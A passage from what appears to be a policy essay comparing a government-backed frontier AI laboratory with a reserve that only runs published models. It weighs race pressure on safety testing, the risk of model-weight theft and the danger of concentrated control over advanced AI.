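The main danger is a faster race. Developers that fear losing their lead have a reason to shorten their safety tests, and a new competitor backed by several governments could increase that pressure. The competitor would also be another target for thieves. If each developer faced the same 5 per cent annual risk as each site in the earlier example, going from five developers to six would raise the chance of at least one theft in a year from about 23 to 26 per cent.

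These risks hardly apply to a reserve that only runs published models. It doesn't push anyone to train faster, and a thief can already download the same weights. A reserve that held a licensed copy of a closed model would need much better security.

Supporters of a laboratory near the frontier usually reply that having fewer developers concentrates power. If one project has all the best AI, anyone who takes over that project has no rival. The OECD.AI post on mid-sized economies argues that international cooperation with distributed governance could prevent a dangerous concentration of AI in public or private hands. A public laboratory might also find it easier to delay a release because it wouldn't have investors waiting for revenue, though frightened governments can be just as impatient.

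The location of the new laboratory matters more than the number of developers. Several American and Chinese companies are already racing, so one more competitor would probably add little pressure. But it could be the first frontier developer outside the two countries, and a group that captured either country would then face a rival it didn't control. The laboratory would have to be close to the frontier to provide this benefit, but it would also speed up the race most there. A government mainly worried about accidents therefore has good reason to stop at an inference reserve, while one mainly worried about capture might reasonably accept the extra risk.
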